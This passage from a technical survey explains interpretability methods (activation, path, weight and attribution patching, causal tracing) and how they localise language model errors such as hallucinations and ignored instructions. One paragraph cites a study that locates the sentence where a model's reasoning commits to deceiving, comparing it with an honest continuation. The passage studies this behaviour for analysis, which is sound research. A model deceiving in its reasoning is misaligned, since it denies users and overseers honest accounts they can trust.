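Wang and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small, with sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model preferred the correct name, here "Mary", to the repeated one in 99.3% of cases. They worked backwards from the output, identifying the heads that affect it directly, then the heads that affect those, and so on. They found a circuit of 26 heads. Three of the main ones copy the correct name to the output, and earlier heads direct their attention away from the repeated name.

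Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of connections. A researcher lists the routes through the network that are thought to matter, feeds the original input to those and a different input to all the others, and measures how much the model's performance changes. They tested this on a two-layer model's ability to continue repeated text. The standard explanation of this ability involves one head in the first layer, induction heads in the second, and specific connections between them. Those connections accounted for only 28.2% of the effect of the two induction heads, and adding routes through the other first-layer heads raised the figure to 48.6%. A localisation can therefore identify important heads but be wrong about most of what passes between them. Even a complete list of routes would only show where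 the behaviour happens, because the paper's definition of localisation explicitly excludes what the parts compute.

Path patching can also rule out connections. In the study of overridden labels in Pythia-1B, two heads in neighbouring layers made the largest direct contributions to the wrong answer. Only 1.6% of the earlier head's effect passed through the later one, so the two seem to contribute to the error in parallel.

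### Instructions that backfire

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, applied patching to a common failure, in which a model says a word that the prompt told it not to say. Each prompt asked for an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and forbade that word. Rana sampled 16 answers to each of 2,500 prompts from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. The model said the forbidden word in 5.4% of samples when the word's probability without the instruction was below 20%, and in 43.9% when that probability was at least 80%.

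For the patching, Rana took 250 prompts, 50 from each of five ranges of this initial probability, and ran each with and without the instruction. The residual stream from the run without the instruction then replaced the one in the run with it, one layer at a time. The score was the change in the forbidden word's probability, given here in percentage points:

| Layer replaced | Prompts where the model obeyed | Prompts where it said the word |
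|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
| 18–19 | up by 1 to 3 | down by 1 at most |
| 20–23 | up by 1 to 6 | down by 5 to 14 |
| 24–25 | up by 2 to 7 | down by 14 to 15 |
| 26–27 | up by 24 to 38 | down by 11 to 14 |

When the model obeyed the instruction, undoing the instruction's effect makes the forbidden word more likely, as expected. When the model disobeyed, undoing the effect makes the word less likely, which means the instruction had raised the probability of the word it forbade. Most of that increase was already visible by layers 20 to 23, whereas in the obedient cases most of the effect appears only in the last two layers.

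Some of the contrast, including part of the falls in the right-hand column, comes from sorting the prompts by outcome. A patch at the last layer replaces nearly everything that determines the output, so the bottom row is close to the total difference between the two runs. If a word had a 10% chance without the instruction, the prompt is unlikely to end up among the failures unless the instruction raised that chance. The layers at which the effect appears are more informative than the contrast.

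The comparison run isn't an example of the model obeying the instruction either, because its prompt didn't forbid the word. The patches therefore show where the instruction takes effect, not where obedient and disobedient runs diverge. Finding that point would require a reference run with an instruction that the model follows, such as the same ban in different words.

Rana also used direct logit attribution on the prompts with the highest initial probabilities. In the last layer, the MLP block raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.43 when the model failed and by 9.66 when it obeyed. The attention block lowered it by 0.78 and 1.18, respectively. The MLP block, which raises the logit most, therefore has a similar effect whether the model fails or obeys.

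These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. The first version reported that patching the earliest layers lowered the word's probability by 10 to 22 percentage points, and placed a turning point at layer 23. In the corrected results, patching the first 18 layers has practically no effect. Rana lists several mistakes in the original code. In one, a failure of step 5 in the procedure above, the program reused stored activations that earlier patches had altered.

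### Heads that drive and resist a hallucination

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, use a reference run that is closer to ideal. They study questions that assume something the picture contradicts, such as the presence of an object that isn't there. Models often go along with such questions. For each picture, the failing input is the misleading question and the reference input is a neutral question about the same picture. The researchers call their method path patching, but the procedure they describe replaces a head's output without singling out a connection, so it is activation patching in the sense used here.

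Their score starts from the wrong answer's advantage:

advantage = log probability of the wrong answer − log probability of the right answer

A head's score is the advantage in the run with the misleading question minus the advantage after the head receives its activation from the neutral run. If the advantage falls from 2.0 to 1.5, the head scores +0.5 and counts as a driving head, because its original activation was favouring the hallucination. If the advantage rises to 2.3, the head scores −0.3 and counts as a resisting head. The scores are averages over 256 examples in each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

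All five models had heads of both kinds, mostly in the middle and later layers. On average, the driving scores added up to 1.51 times the resisting scores. Resistance was more concentrated: the top five resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of all resistance, and the top five driving heads for 14.0% of the drive. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as an imbalance that favors the false premise. The 1.51 ratio is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because the misleading question raises the wrong answer's advantage and the patches undo the question's influence. If the heads' effects are roughly additive, the driving scores have to outweigh the resisting ones. The concentration of resistance doesn't follow from the set-up in this way.

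To check the scores, Jiang and colleagues switched heads off while the models wrote full answers to 500 new examples. Switching off the driving heads (30 to 64, depending on the model) lowered the hallucination rate in every model, by amounts ranging from 4.6 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B (from 30.5 to 25.9%) to 26.2 points in InternVL3-8B (from 69.0 to 42.9%). Switching off resisting heads raised the rate, and switching off the same number of random heads made little difference. They had chosen the heads using false claims about which objects were present, but switching off the driving heads also reduced false claims about an object's properties or its relation to other objects. The lists of heads were fairly stable. When they repeated the search on separate halves of the examples, the top 30 driving heads overlapped by 79.6% on average and the top 30 resisting heads by 64.7%.

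This is good evidence that the heads contribute to the error, but they clearly don't account for all of it, since most of the hallucinations remained in every model after the heads were removed. The objection about conflicting prompts applies here, because a head can get a driving score just by passing on the false premise. Jiang and colleagues caution that one can't infer from their labels what signal a head processes.

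They also tried switching off the driving heads only when a probe on the resisting heads detected a conflict. In LLaVA-7B, this lowered the hallucination rate from 86.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy on the neutral questions fell from 63.4% to 56.9%. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the hallucination rate fell from 28.8% to 24.1% and accuracy hardly changed.

### What the score hides

The same patch can look important or unimportant depending on how researchers score it. The table below uses the earlier example, where the logit difference is −2 in the failing run and +3 in the reference run. For simplicity, it assumes that the model chooses between only two tokens.

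| Logit difference after patching | Share of the logit gap recovered | Share of the probability gap recovered | Answer corrected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | −0.20 | −0.09 | No |
| −0.5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | No |
| +0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes |
| +1 | 0.60 | 0.73 | Yes |

If researchers count only corrected answers, the second patch scores zero, although it closes almost a third of the gap. Two or three such components could jointly cause the error, and patching them one at a time would miss them all. Zhang's experiment used this kind of count, which is another reason to be cautious about its negative result. Probabilities preserve partial effects but distort them, because the same change in logits moves the probability a lot near 50% and hardly at all near 0 or 100%. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, but recommend computing several scores because they take almost no extra computation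 once the model has run.

The logit difference can make a patch that merely damages the model look like a partial repair. This is especially a problem when studying errors, because the failing run gives the wrong token a high logit, which damage is likely to lower. In the example, a patch that gave the two tokens equal logits would raise the difference from −2 to 0, a recovery of 0.4. Looking at the two logits separately helps distinguish damage from repair, because a real repair should raise the right token's logit.

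Another check is to insert a random activation of the same size. Zhang did this for the one head that seemed to matter, head 2 in layer 20 of InternVL3-8B. Activations from another question corrected 16 of 50 errors, and random activations corrected 7. With so few examples, the difference could be chance (p = 0.056). Replacing the activations of a different head in the same layer corrected none, so the location seems to matter, but it is doubtful whether the copied information does.

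Some components push against the output, and measuring only the total effect of several components can hide them. Wang and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that consistently lower the score of the correct name, and speculate that they keep the model from being overconfident. In the study of left and right by Stöhr and colleagues, recoveries for single heads in Gemma3-4B ranged from −0.28 to 1.0. If researchers patch a group containing half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones, they may recover the whole gap and think they have found everything. Heimersheim and Nanda regard this problem as unsolved. Researchers can instead compare the model's entire output distribution, which penalises deviations in both directions but also picks up changes unrelated to the error.

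Averages also hide opposing effects. A head that contributes to the error on half the examples and counteracts it equally on the other half has an average score of zero. For a particular failing run, that run's score matters more than the average, even if it is noisier.

### The cost of testing everything

Each replacement requires its own forward pass. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so testing every head on one pair of inputs takes 1,024 passes if researchers replace a head's output at all positions together. Testing every head separately at each position of a 50-token prompt takes 51,200 passes, and doing that for a hundred pairs takes more than five million.

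Each pass is short because the model usually has to produce only one token. Zhang reports running 12,600 passes in about five minutes on a single graphics processor, for a model of similar size. But the numbers of layers, positions, heads and pairs that the paper lists multiply to 100,800, so one of the figures must be wrong. Five million passes at that speed would take between about four hours and a day and a half, depending on which count is right. Stöhr and colleagues give the amount of computation as a reason for choosing models with only 3 to 4 billion parameters.

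A model has more connections than components. GPT-2 small has 144 heads but 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, and the earlier head in each pair can influence the later one through its queries, keys or values. That makes 28,512 connections. After two passes to store the activations, testing each connection takes two more. Wang and colleagues kept this manageable by working backwards from the output and following only the strongest connections. The alternative is to estimate the effects from gradients, which, as *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together.

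## Causal tracing and other choices of comparison run

Since patching only picks up differences between two runs, even a small change to the second prompt can lead to a different localisation. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", which a model should complete with "Mary". The second prompt can vary the three names in several ways:

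| Names in the second prompt | What changes | What patching traces |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is John, still the second name | Which name is the answer |
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is John, now the first name | Which name is the answer, and its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | Whether the model registers the repetition |

A component that only tracks the answer's position would show up with the second pair of names but not with the first.

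For some errors, no closely matching input gives the right answer. If a model never learned a fact, no rewording will produce it. If it gets a sign wrong in a determinant, the nearest problem it solves may be a matrix with different numbers at most positions. Agent runs are even harder to compare, since their texts soon differ. In these cases, researchers have to corrupt the input or accept a looser match.

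### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, took the first route. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers, recalls facts, and they made the comparison run by adding noise to the prompt. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of":

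1. Run the prompt normally and store the activations. The probability of "Seattle" is 0.923.
2. Run it again, adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the embeddings themselves. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noised prompt once more, but restore the stored state at one position and layer. Let the later layers compute as usual, and read the probability again.
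4. Repeat step 3 for every position and layer.

Each restored state then gets a score:

tracing effect = p(Seattle, noised prompt with the state restored) − p(Seattle, noised prompt)

Suppose restoring one state raises the probability to 0.400. Its tracing effect is 0.399, or about 43% of the 0.922 that the noise removed. This is denoising, as described in the previous section, except that the researchers created the failing run themselves.

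Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring states in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected so close to the output.

Meng and colleagues then tried to separate the effects of the MLP blocks from those of the attention blocks. Restoring a single block did almost nothing, so they restored blocks in ten neighbouring layers together. At the subject's last token, restoring the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring the attention blocks recovered up to 1.6. They also restored a state while holding the MLP blocks at that position at their noised values. States in the lowest layers lost their effect, while those in higher layers mostly kept it. This suggests that the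 MLP blocks in between are essential to processing the subject, and Meng and colleagues proposed that they retrieve its properties.

Individual facts can deviate from the average. In "Mitsubishi Electric", the decisive token was the first word rather than the last. Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in another model, GPT-J, and many had their strongest effect outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually intervene. (They also found that tracing is a poor guide to which layer to edit.)

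Both groups selected facts that the model gets right. Hase and colleagues said they did this to make sure there was some knowledge to find. An error needs a different set-up. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Measuring how much of the probability of "Canberra" a restored state brings back would be of little use, because the normal run gave it hardly any. Researchers could instead trace "Sydney", adding noise to "Australia" and looking for the states that make the wrong answer likely again. But this would show how information about Australia reaches the output, and a model that answers correctly might use the same route.

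Finding where the answer went wrong requires restoring states from a run that gets it right, and the score should compare "Canberra" with "Sydney". Tracing the wrong answer can still be a useful first check. If adding noise to the subject barely lowers the wrong answer's probability, the error probably doesn't depend on the subject, and may come from another part of the prompt or from a general bias, such as producing the digit 1 too often.

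### Noise or a different word

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much the results depend on the noise by comparing it with swapping the subject for a related one with the same number of tokens, such as replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum. They built 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched the MLP blocks of GPT-2 XL at the subject's last token, five layers at a time. With noise, the patching effect peaked clearly around layer 16, but this peak almost disappeared with swapped subjects. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

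Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, so one can't simply discount the peaks it produces. When GPT-J added or subtracted numbers, swapping the numbers gave peaks up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

Zhang and Nanda also tried both methods on the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small for choosing between two names. They altered the repeated name and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. Both methods missed much of the circuit, and they detected different heads. When Zhang and Nanda scored effects by probability, swapping found one of the three heads that copy the right name to the output, and noise found none. On a task where GPT-2 small must complete a date range with a later year, the two sets of heads hardly overlapped, and most of those found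 with noise didn't match earlier studies of that circuit.

One possible reason is that noise pushes the model out of its normal range. In ordinary sentences, the three name-copying heads give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. They behave the same way after a swap, with the two names' roles reversed. After noise, they split their attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored the outputs of the earlier heads that normally direct this attention. This recovered the entire logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is full recovery) but only 0.49 after noise, so the noise must also have disturbed something else.

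They call this evidence tentative and don't dismiss results obtained with noise, but they recommend swapping tokens wherever possible. The strength of the noise matters too. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, the model can recover the right answer unaided, which leaves little to restore. Too much noise causes damage that wasn't part of the original error, and a component can score well just by repairing that damage.

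### What the metric and the window add

The way of scoring also changed where the effects appeared. Zhang and Nanda divided the total effect at the subject's last token by the total effect at its middle tokens:

| Comparison run | Scored by probability | Scored by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noised subject | 1.74 | 0.77 |

One of the main findings of causal tracing is that the last token is important, but this effect is much weaker when scored by logit difference. When the comparison run uses noise, the middle tokens even score higher than the last one.

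Probability can also hide components such as the two heads that Wang and colleagues found working against the right name, and this weakness matters more for errors. After a swap, the right name's average probability was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. One head lowered it by 0.022 and narrowly missed the detection threshold. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detectable, though the logit difference still revealed both. The same problem is likely in a real failing run, where the right answer often starts with a probability near zero.

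Restoring several layers at once, as Meng and colleagues did, makes peaks sharper. Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of three, five and ten layers, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed effects did. The layers in a window may produce an effect together that none produces alone, or restoring them all may stop corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak reported "at layer 17" with a window of ten therefore reflects the restoration of all ten layers. Zhang and Nanda suggest testing single layers first.

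The choice of tokens to change also matters. When the researchers changed the first mention of each name and left the repetition alone, almost every combination of method and metric found all three name-copying heads, most of which the earlier tests had missed.

### Reworded prompts and similar cases

Swapping the subject works well for studying a fact the model knows, but it doesn't supply a run in which the model avoids a particular error. Rewording the prompt sometimes produces such a run. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026), in *Fragile Reasoning*, changed names or number formats in 677 school maths problems, for example writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5". Depending on the model, this turned a right answer into a wrong one in 28.8 to 45.1% of cases. At least in this kind of problem, then, many prompts that the model gets wrong have a close variant that it gets right.

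For 60 such failures per model, Han and colleagues copied the residual stream from the successful run, one layer at a time, at the positions where the prompts differed. This repaired 43 failures in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that the failures are localised in Llama and spread out in the other two models.

The contrast between the models may come partly from the method. If the two prompts line up token by token, copying the states in the earliest layers practically turns the reworded problem back into the original, which the model solves. That should repair nearly every failure in any model. A score of 0 out of 60 therefore suggests that the tokens didn't line up, which can easily happen when "$5" becomes "5 dollars", or that the patch missed some of the difference.

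If no rewording works, researchers can use other questions that the model answers correctly. Copying activations from a single such question is risky, because they also carry that question's answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) avoids this by measuring how strongly the model's activations favour the right token when it succeeds, then giving each failing case the median level of support for its own right answer. Across eight models, the right token then came first in 83.0 to 92.2% of failures. A random change of the same size achieved this in at most 0.6% of failures, and adjusting only the support for the competing answer did so in 2.6 to 7.6%.

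In these cases, too little support for the right answer was evidently a bigger problem than too much support for the wrong one. But the researchers must know the right answer to make the change, and pushing the model towards it is close to supplying the answer. The test measures how much support is missing, but doesn't show which earlier component caused the shortfall.

### The same input in a sister model

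The comparison run can also use the same input with a different model. Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, produces a second model with the same architecture but different weights. If one of the two models answers the question correctly, it can provide the reference run. Both runs have the same tokens in the same positions and the same right answer, so a patch can't succeed by copying in the answer to another question.

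*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which copies activations from one model into another. Two fine-tuned versions of Llama-7B tracked entities described in a text better than the original did. Copying the outputs of one group of attention heads, which retrieve the answer, from the fine-tuned models into the original was enough to raise its performance to theirs.

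The result of a patch also depends on which part of the activations it copies. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the base model at layer 18. Copying only the part along the directions where one might have expected the improvement raised accuracy from 36.3% to 37.3%. Copying the part along a few directions in which the two models differed most raised it to 73.0%. The second result shows that the layer carries most of the gain, but it doesn't show what those directions represent, because the method selects them by how much the models differ.

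Cross-model patching also doesn't identify which weights are responsible. Suppose fine-tuning causes an early neuron to detect an instruction, and a later head, whose weights haven't changed, passes the signal on. Copying the head's activation into the base model restores the behaviour, because that activation already contains the neuron's signal. Copying the head's weights has no effect, but copying the neuron's weights restores the behaviour, because the head then receives the signal and passes it on.

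Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, turn this into a method. They keep the input fixed, replace one component's weights in the base model with those from the fine-tuned model, and measure how much of the gap closes:

effect of the weights = (F(base with the component's new weights) − F(base)) / (F(fine-tuned) − F(base))

F can be any score. Researchers studying instructions such as writing in capital letters used an internal score, because no single token shows whether the model has complied. They averaged the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations with and without the instruction to get a direction, then defined F as the similarity between that direction and the residual stream at a chosen layer and position. They limited the analysis to six kinds of instruction because the direction was too weak for the others.

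In Llama-3.2-3B, patching activations for the capital-letters instruction mainly picked out heads in the middle layers, while patching weights mainly picked out neurons in early layers. Switching off a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but transplanting their weights into the base model restored little. Transplanting the early neurons restored much more. Sun and colleagues infer that the neurons produce the signal and the heads collect and route it.

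They also traced which neurons supply the top twenty heads. Averaged over those heads and all six instructions, these neurons overlapped by 35% with the ones that weight patching had found. This supports their account, although some overlap is to be expected because both searches favour neurons whose weight changes serve the same target. They use "source" to mean the differences between two particular models, at the level of heads and neurons, not an ultimate origin.

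Weight patching normally changes a component at every token position. An earlier method, *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), can switch the fine-tuned weights on at only some positions. The paper used this to locate newly learned facts in small models trained on synthetic data.

Neither of these studies set out to explain an error. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, comes closer, with a judgment that fine-tuning often made worse. The models had to say whether a German text was by a human or an AI. The score, d′, measures how well their answers separate the two kinds of text. Guessing gives 0, and a negative score means that the answers tend to be the wrong way round. Laubrock combined the lower layers of one model with the upper layers of its sister, and separately swapped activations between them at layer 16. These are results for the 32-layer model Apertus on summaries of textbook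 chapters:

| Model | d′ |
|---|---|
| Base model | +0.43 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | +0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest from the base model | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations for the text | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's activations for the question after the text | +0.41 |

Replacing the early weights removes the deficit, but by layer 16 the activations at the question, which comes after the text, carry it. These results are compatible because the early layers process the question as well as the text. Patching only the activations at layer 16 would have revealed the right positions but not the role of the early weights.

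The combined models are harder to interpret than the table suggests. One did worse than the fine-tuned model whose early layers it received. Another had only its first layer fine-tuned and scored +0.73, better than either parent. When Laubrock repeated the test with short chat messages, early base layers again removed the effect of fine-tuning, but eight early fine-tuned layers didn't reproduce that effect. Laubrock also cautions that early weights can be enough to transfer a difference even if the model doesn't compute it there.

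## Gradient-based attribution and its errors

Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every component tested. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, far too many to replace one at a time. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these replacements from three passes through the network.

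### Gradient times change

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, starts from the idea that a patch is a small change to one part of a large network, so its effect should be roughly proportional to its size. The gradient supplies the proportion. It is the rate at which the score, for example the logit difference, responds to a very slight change in one activation during the failing run:

estimated effect = gradient in the failing run · (reference activation − failing activation)

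Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.2 in the failing run and 0.7 in the reference run, and the gradient is 3. Patching the neuron should then raise the logit difference by about 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A head's output is a vector, so the dot there means multiplying matching entries and adding the products.

Attribution patching approximates activation patching with the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Let M(a) be the model's score when a component's activation is a and all later components respond to it. Activation patching changes the activation by δ and measures M(a + δ) − M(a). Attribution patching estimates this difference as M′(a) · δ, which treats the rest of the network as linear.

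The method is fast because all the gradients come from the same run, so a single backward pass can calculate them. The pass starts at the score and works towards the input, calculating each layer's gradients from those of the layer after it. One forward pass on each input supplies the activations, and the rest is multiplication. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. Nanda estimates that patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take 30,000 times as much computation.

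The straight line also makes the estimates additive, so the estimate for an attention block is the sum of the estimates for its heads. This is convenient, but it means the method can't represent the AND and OR arrangements described earlier.

*The Point of No Return* (2026) applies attribution patching to the sentence in a model's written reasoning where the model commits to deceiving. For each attention head, the researchers multiply the gradient in the deceptive continuation by the difference between the head's activations in that continuation and in an honest one, then add up the results over the sentence. They pair the tokens of the two continuations by position, but the words differ, so part of each difference presumably reflects wording rather than honesty.

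### Flat stretches and bends

The estimate fails when the gradient at the starting point differs greatly from the gradient along the rest of the path. Suppose an activation a affects later components only when it exceeds 1, so that M(a) = max(0, a − 1). The activation is 0 in the failing run and 3 in the reference run. The gradient at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0, but the true effect is M(3) − M(0) = 2.

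*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses a similar example and proposes integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the whole path. Here the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3. Multiplying this by the input's change of 3 gives the correct attribution of 2. In practice, researchers sample the gradient at a number of points. Three would be enough here, because the gradients at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 1 and 1.

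Sundararajan and colleagues developed integrated gradients for inputs such as pixels, and showed that the contributions add up to the difference in output between the two inputs. If only one activation changes along the path, the method therefore gives its exact patching effect, apart from sampling error.

But giving every component its own path takes a lot of computation. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, calculate that using ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Patching all those heads exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes. Some circuit-finding tools instead move all activations along the path together, which takes at most one pass per point. The result then reflects each component's contribution while everything else is changing too, so it no longer estimates the effect of patching that component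 alone.

In the second kind of failure, the gradient isn't zero but changes along the way. Take M(a) = a², with the activation moving from 1 to 3. The gradient at 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4, but the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The next term of the Taylor expansion supplies the rest. It is half the curvature (the rate at which the gradient itself changes) times the square of the change:

½ × 2 × 2² = 4

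Squares like this occur in real transformers because an attention head multiplies a query by a key, and both can depend on the same vector. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with single numbers. The input is 3, the query is 4 times the input and the key is 5 times the input, so their product is 12 × 15 = 180. Setting the input to 0 lowers the product by 180, but the gradient-based estimate of the drop is 360, because it counts the input's full effect once through the query and again through the key. Edin and colleagues correct this by halving the gradient.

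The second-order term doesn't help with max(0, a − 1). The curvature at 0 is also 0, so the corrected estimate is still 0. Curvature measured at the starting point only describes the function near that point, so finding a bend further along requires measurements at other points.

### Components that the estimate misses

Nanda, like Kramár and colleagues, considers it worse to miss an important component than to include an unimportant one. Researchers can patch the highest-ranked components exactly and discard any that have no effect, but they have no reason to check a component that ranks near the bottom. In Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why important components rank that low.

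One error comes from saturated attention, a version of the flat stretch. A head scores the positions it can read from, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and in the failing run the misleading one scores 8 points higher, which gives it 99.97% of the weight. A patch that lowers its score by 10 points would cut its weight to 12%. But near the starting point, slight changes in the score barely change the weight, so the gradient-based estimate is a fall of only about 0.3 percentage points. Attribution patching would therefore miss the score that made the head read from the wrong position.

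To avoid this, Kramár and colleagues calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only to estimate how those weights affect the score. Doing this for all the queries and keys in the model takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

The other cause is cancellation. A component can raise the score directly and lower it through a later component. If the direct effect is +5.0 logits and the indirect effect is −4.5, patching the component changes the score by +0.5. If an estimate makes the indirect effect 11% too large, the estimated total is almost zero.

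To fix this, repeat the backward pass once for every layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In the example, blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves an estimate of +5.0, so the average is no longer zero. The average is used to rank components and does not estimate the effect itself. Among the neurons that Pythia-12B's original ranking missed most badly, Kramár and colleagues highlight three that moved up sharply. Two had direct effects about 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been among its indirect effects.

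Kramár and colleagues call attribution patching with both remedies AtP* and recommend it for single pairs of prompts. They consider the repeated backward passes less useful over many prompts, because a component's effects that cancel on one pair often don't cancel on another. Someone studying one failing run can't rely on averaging, so the extra passes are more useful in that case.

To check what the ranking has missed, they also set aside the top components, patch random subsets of the rest, and use the results to calculate an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the largest effect among those remaining components. They report the accuracy of the ranking but not of the estimated effect sizes. They chose their main prompts so that the smallest model would complete them well, which leaves open whether failing runs are harder to analyze.

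A gradient can also vanish when the approximation is accurate. In another example from Edin and colleagues, a head gives two positions half its weight each, and both positions carry the same information. Lowering either score moves the weight to the other position, so the output stays the same. Exact patching of one score would also find no effect, because this is an OR arrangement inside a single head. Edin and colleagues flatten the softmax during the backward pass, so that the gradient approximates a change to several scores at once. With this and two other changes, including the halving, they got the best results on the circuit-finding part of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. Zhang and Wang tested the same method on the effects of single heads and found it less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. These results are compatible because the method was designed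 to estimate the effects of joint changes, but researchers have to decide whether they want to measure those or the effects of single heads.

### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang compared estimates with exact patches in models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-9B. The median error for attention heads was between 4 and 7% in the four models where they report it. For the whole residual stream at a layer, it was 42 to 45%. These results agree with Nanda's experience that the method works for small activations, such as a head's output, and fails for large ones. For neurons, the median error was 33 to 35% before the activation function and 4 to 6% after it.

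Most of the curvature that causes the error arises in later components, as they process the changed activation, so inspecting the patched component can't reveal it. Across three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole path from a neuron to the score was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and that the two were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors of more than 750%, far worse than no correction.

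The second-order term for the whole network has the same form as in the squared example. For a vector, it is ½ · δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M, known as the Hessian. This matrix would be enormous, but a second backward pass, taken through the first, gives the product Hδ directly. Zhang and Wang add the term to the estimate and also use it to judge the estimate:

reliability score = |second-order term| / |first-order estimate|

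Despite the name, a high score means the error is large relative to the estimate. For M(a) = a², moving from a = 1 to a = 3, the estimate and the term it omits are both 4, so the score is 1. At that score, including the omitted term could double the estimate or cancel it, depending on the term's sign.

In their implementation, the correction took 2.2 seconds per prompt for Pythia-410M, compared with 0.8 for attribution patching. It reduced the median error for heads by 72% in that model, by 75% in GPT-2 small, and by 90% in both Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-2B. These medians cover all heads, but most heads have little influence on any given answer. The table shows the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, and "facts" means completing factual statements.

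| Model and task | Attribution patching | Corrected in one step | Corrected in five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error because the patches were so large that the curvature at the start no longer described the path. Splitting the path into five steps and recomputing the gradient and curvature at each step fixed this.

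On factual statements, even five steps left errors of 41 to 57%. Curvature may not fully explain these errors. In Gemma-2-2B, integrated gradients with ten points had an error of 40.6%, almost the same as the five-step correction, although both methods should approach the exact effect. Since the two methods settle on almost the same wrong value, something other than the shape of the path probably contributes to the gap between the estimates and the measurements.

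Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small shows how an estimate can mislead a search. The head detects repeated words, and its true effect on the names task is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, so researchers could have known from it not to trust the estimate.

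Zhang and Wang turn this into a three-step procedure: screen all components with attribution patching, flag those with a high reliability score, and fix only those. In a Pythia-410M sample, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged estimates were off by that much. On GPT-2 small, they report that a threshold of 0.1 achieved 97% of the full improvement with 28% of the compute.

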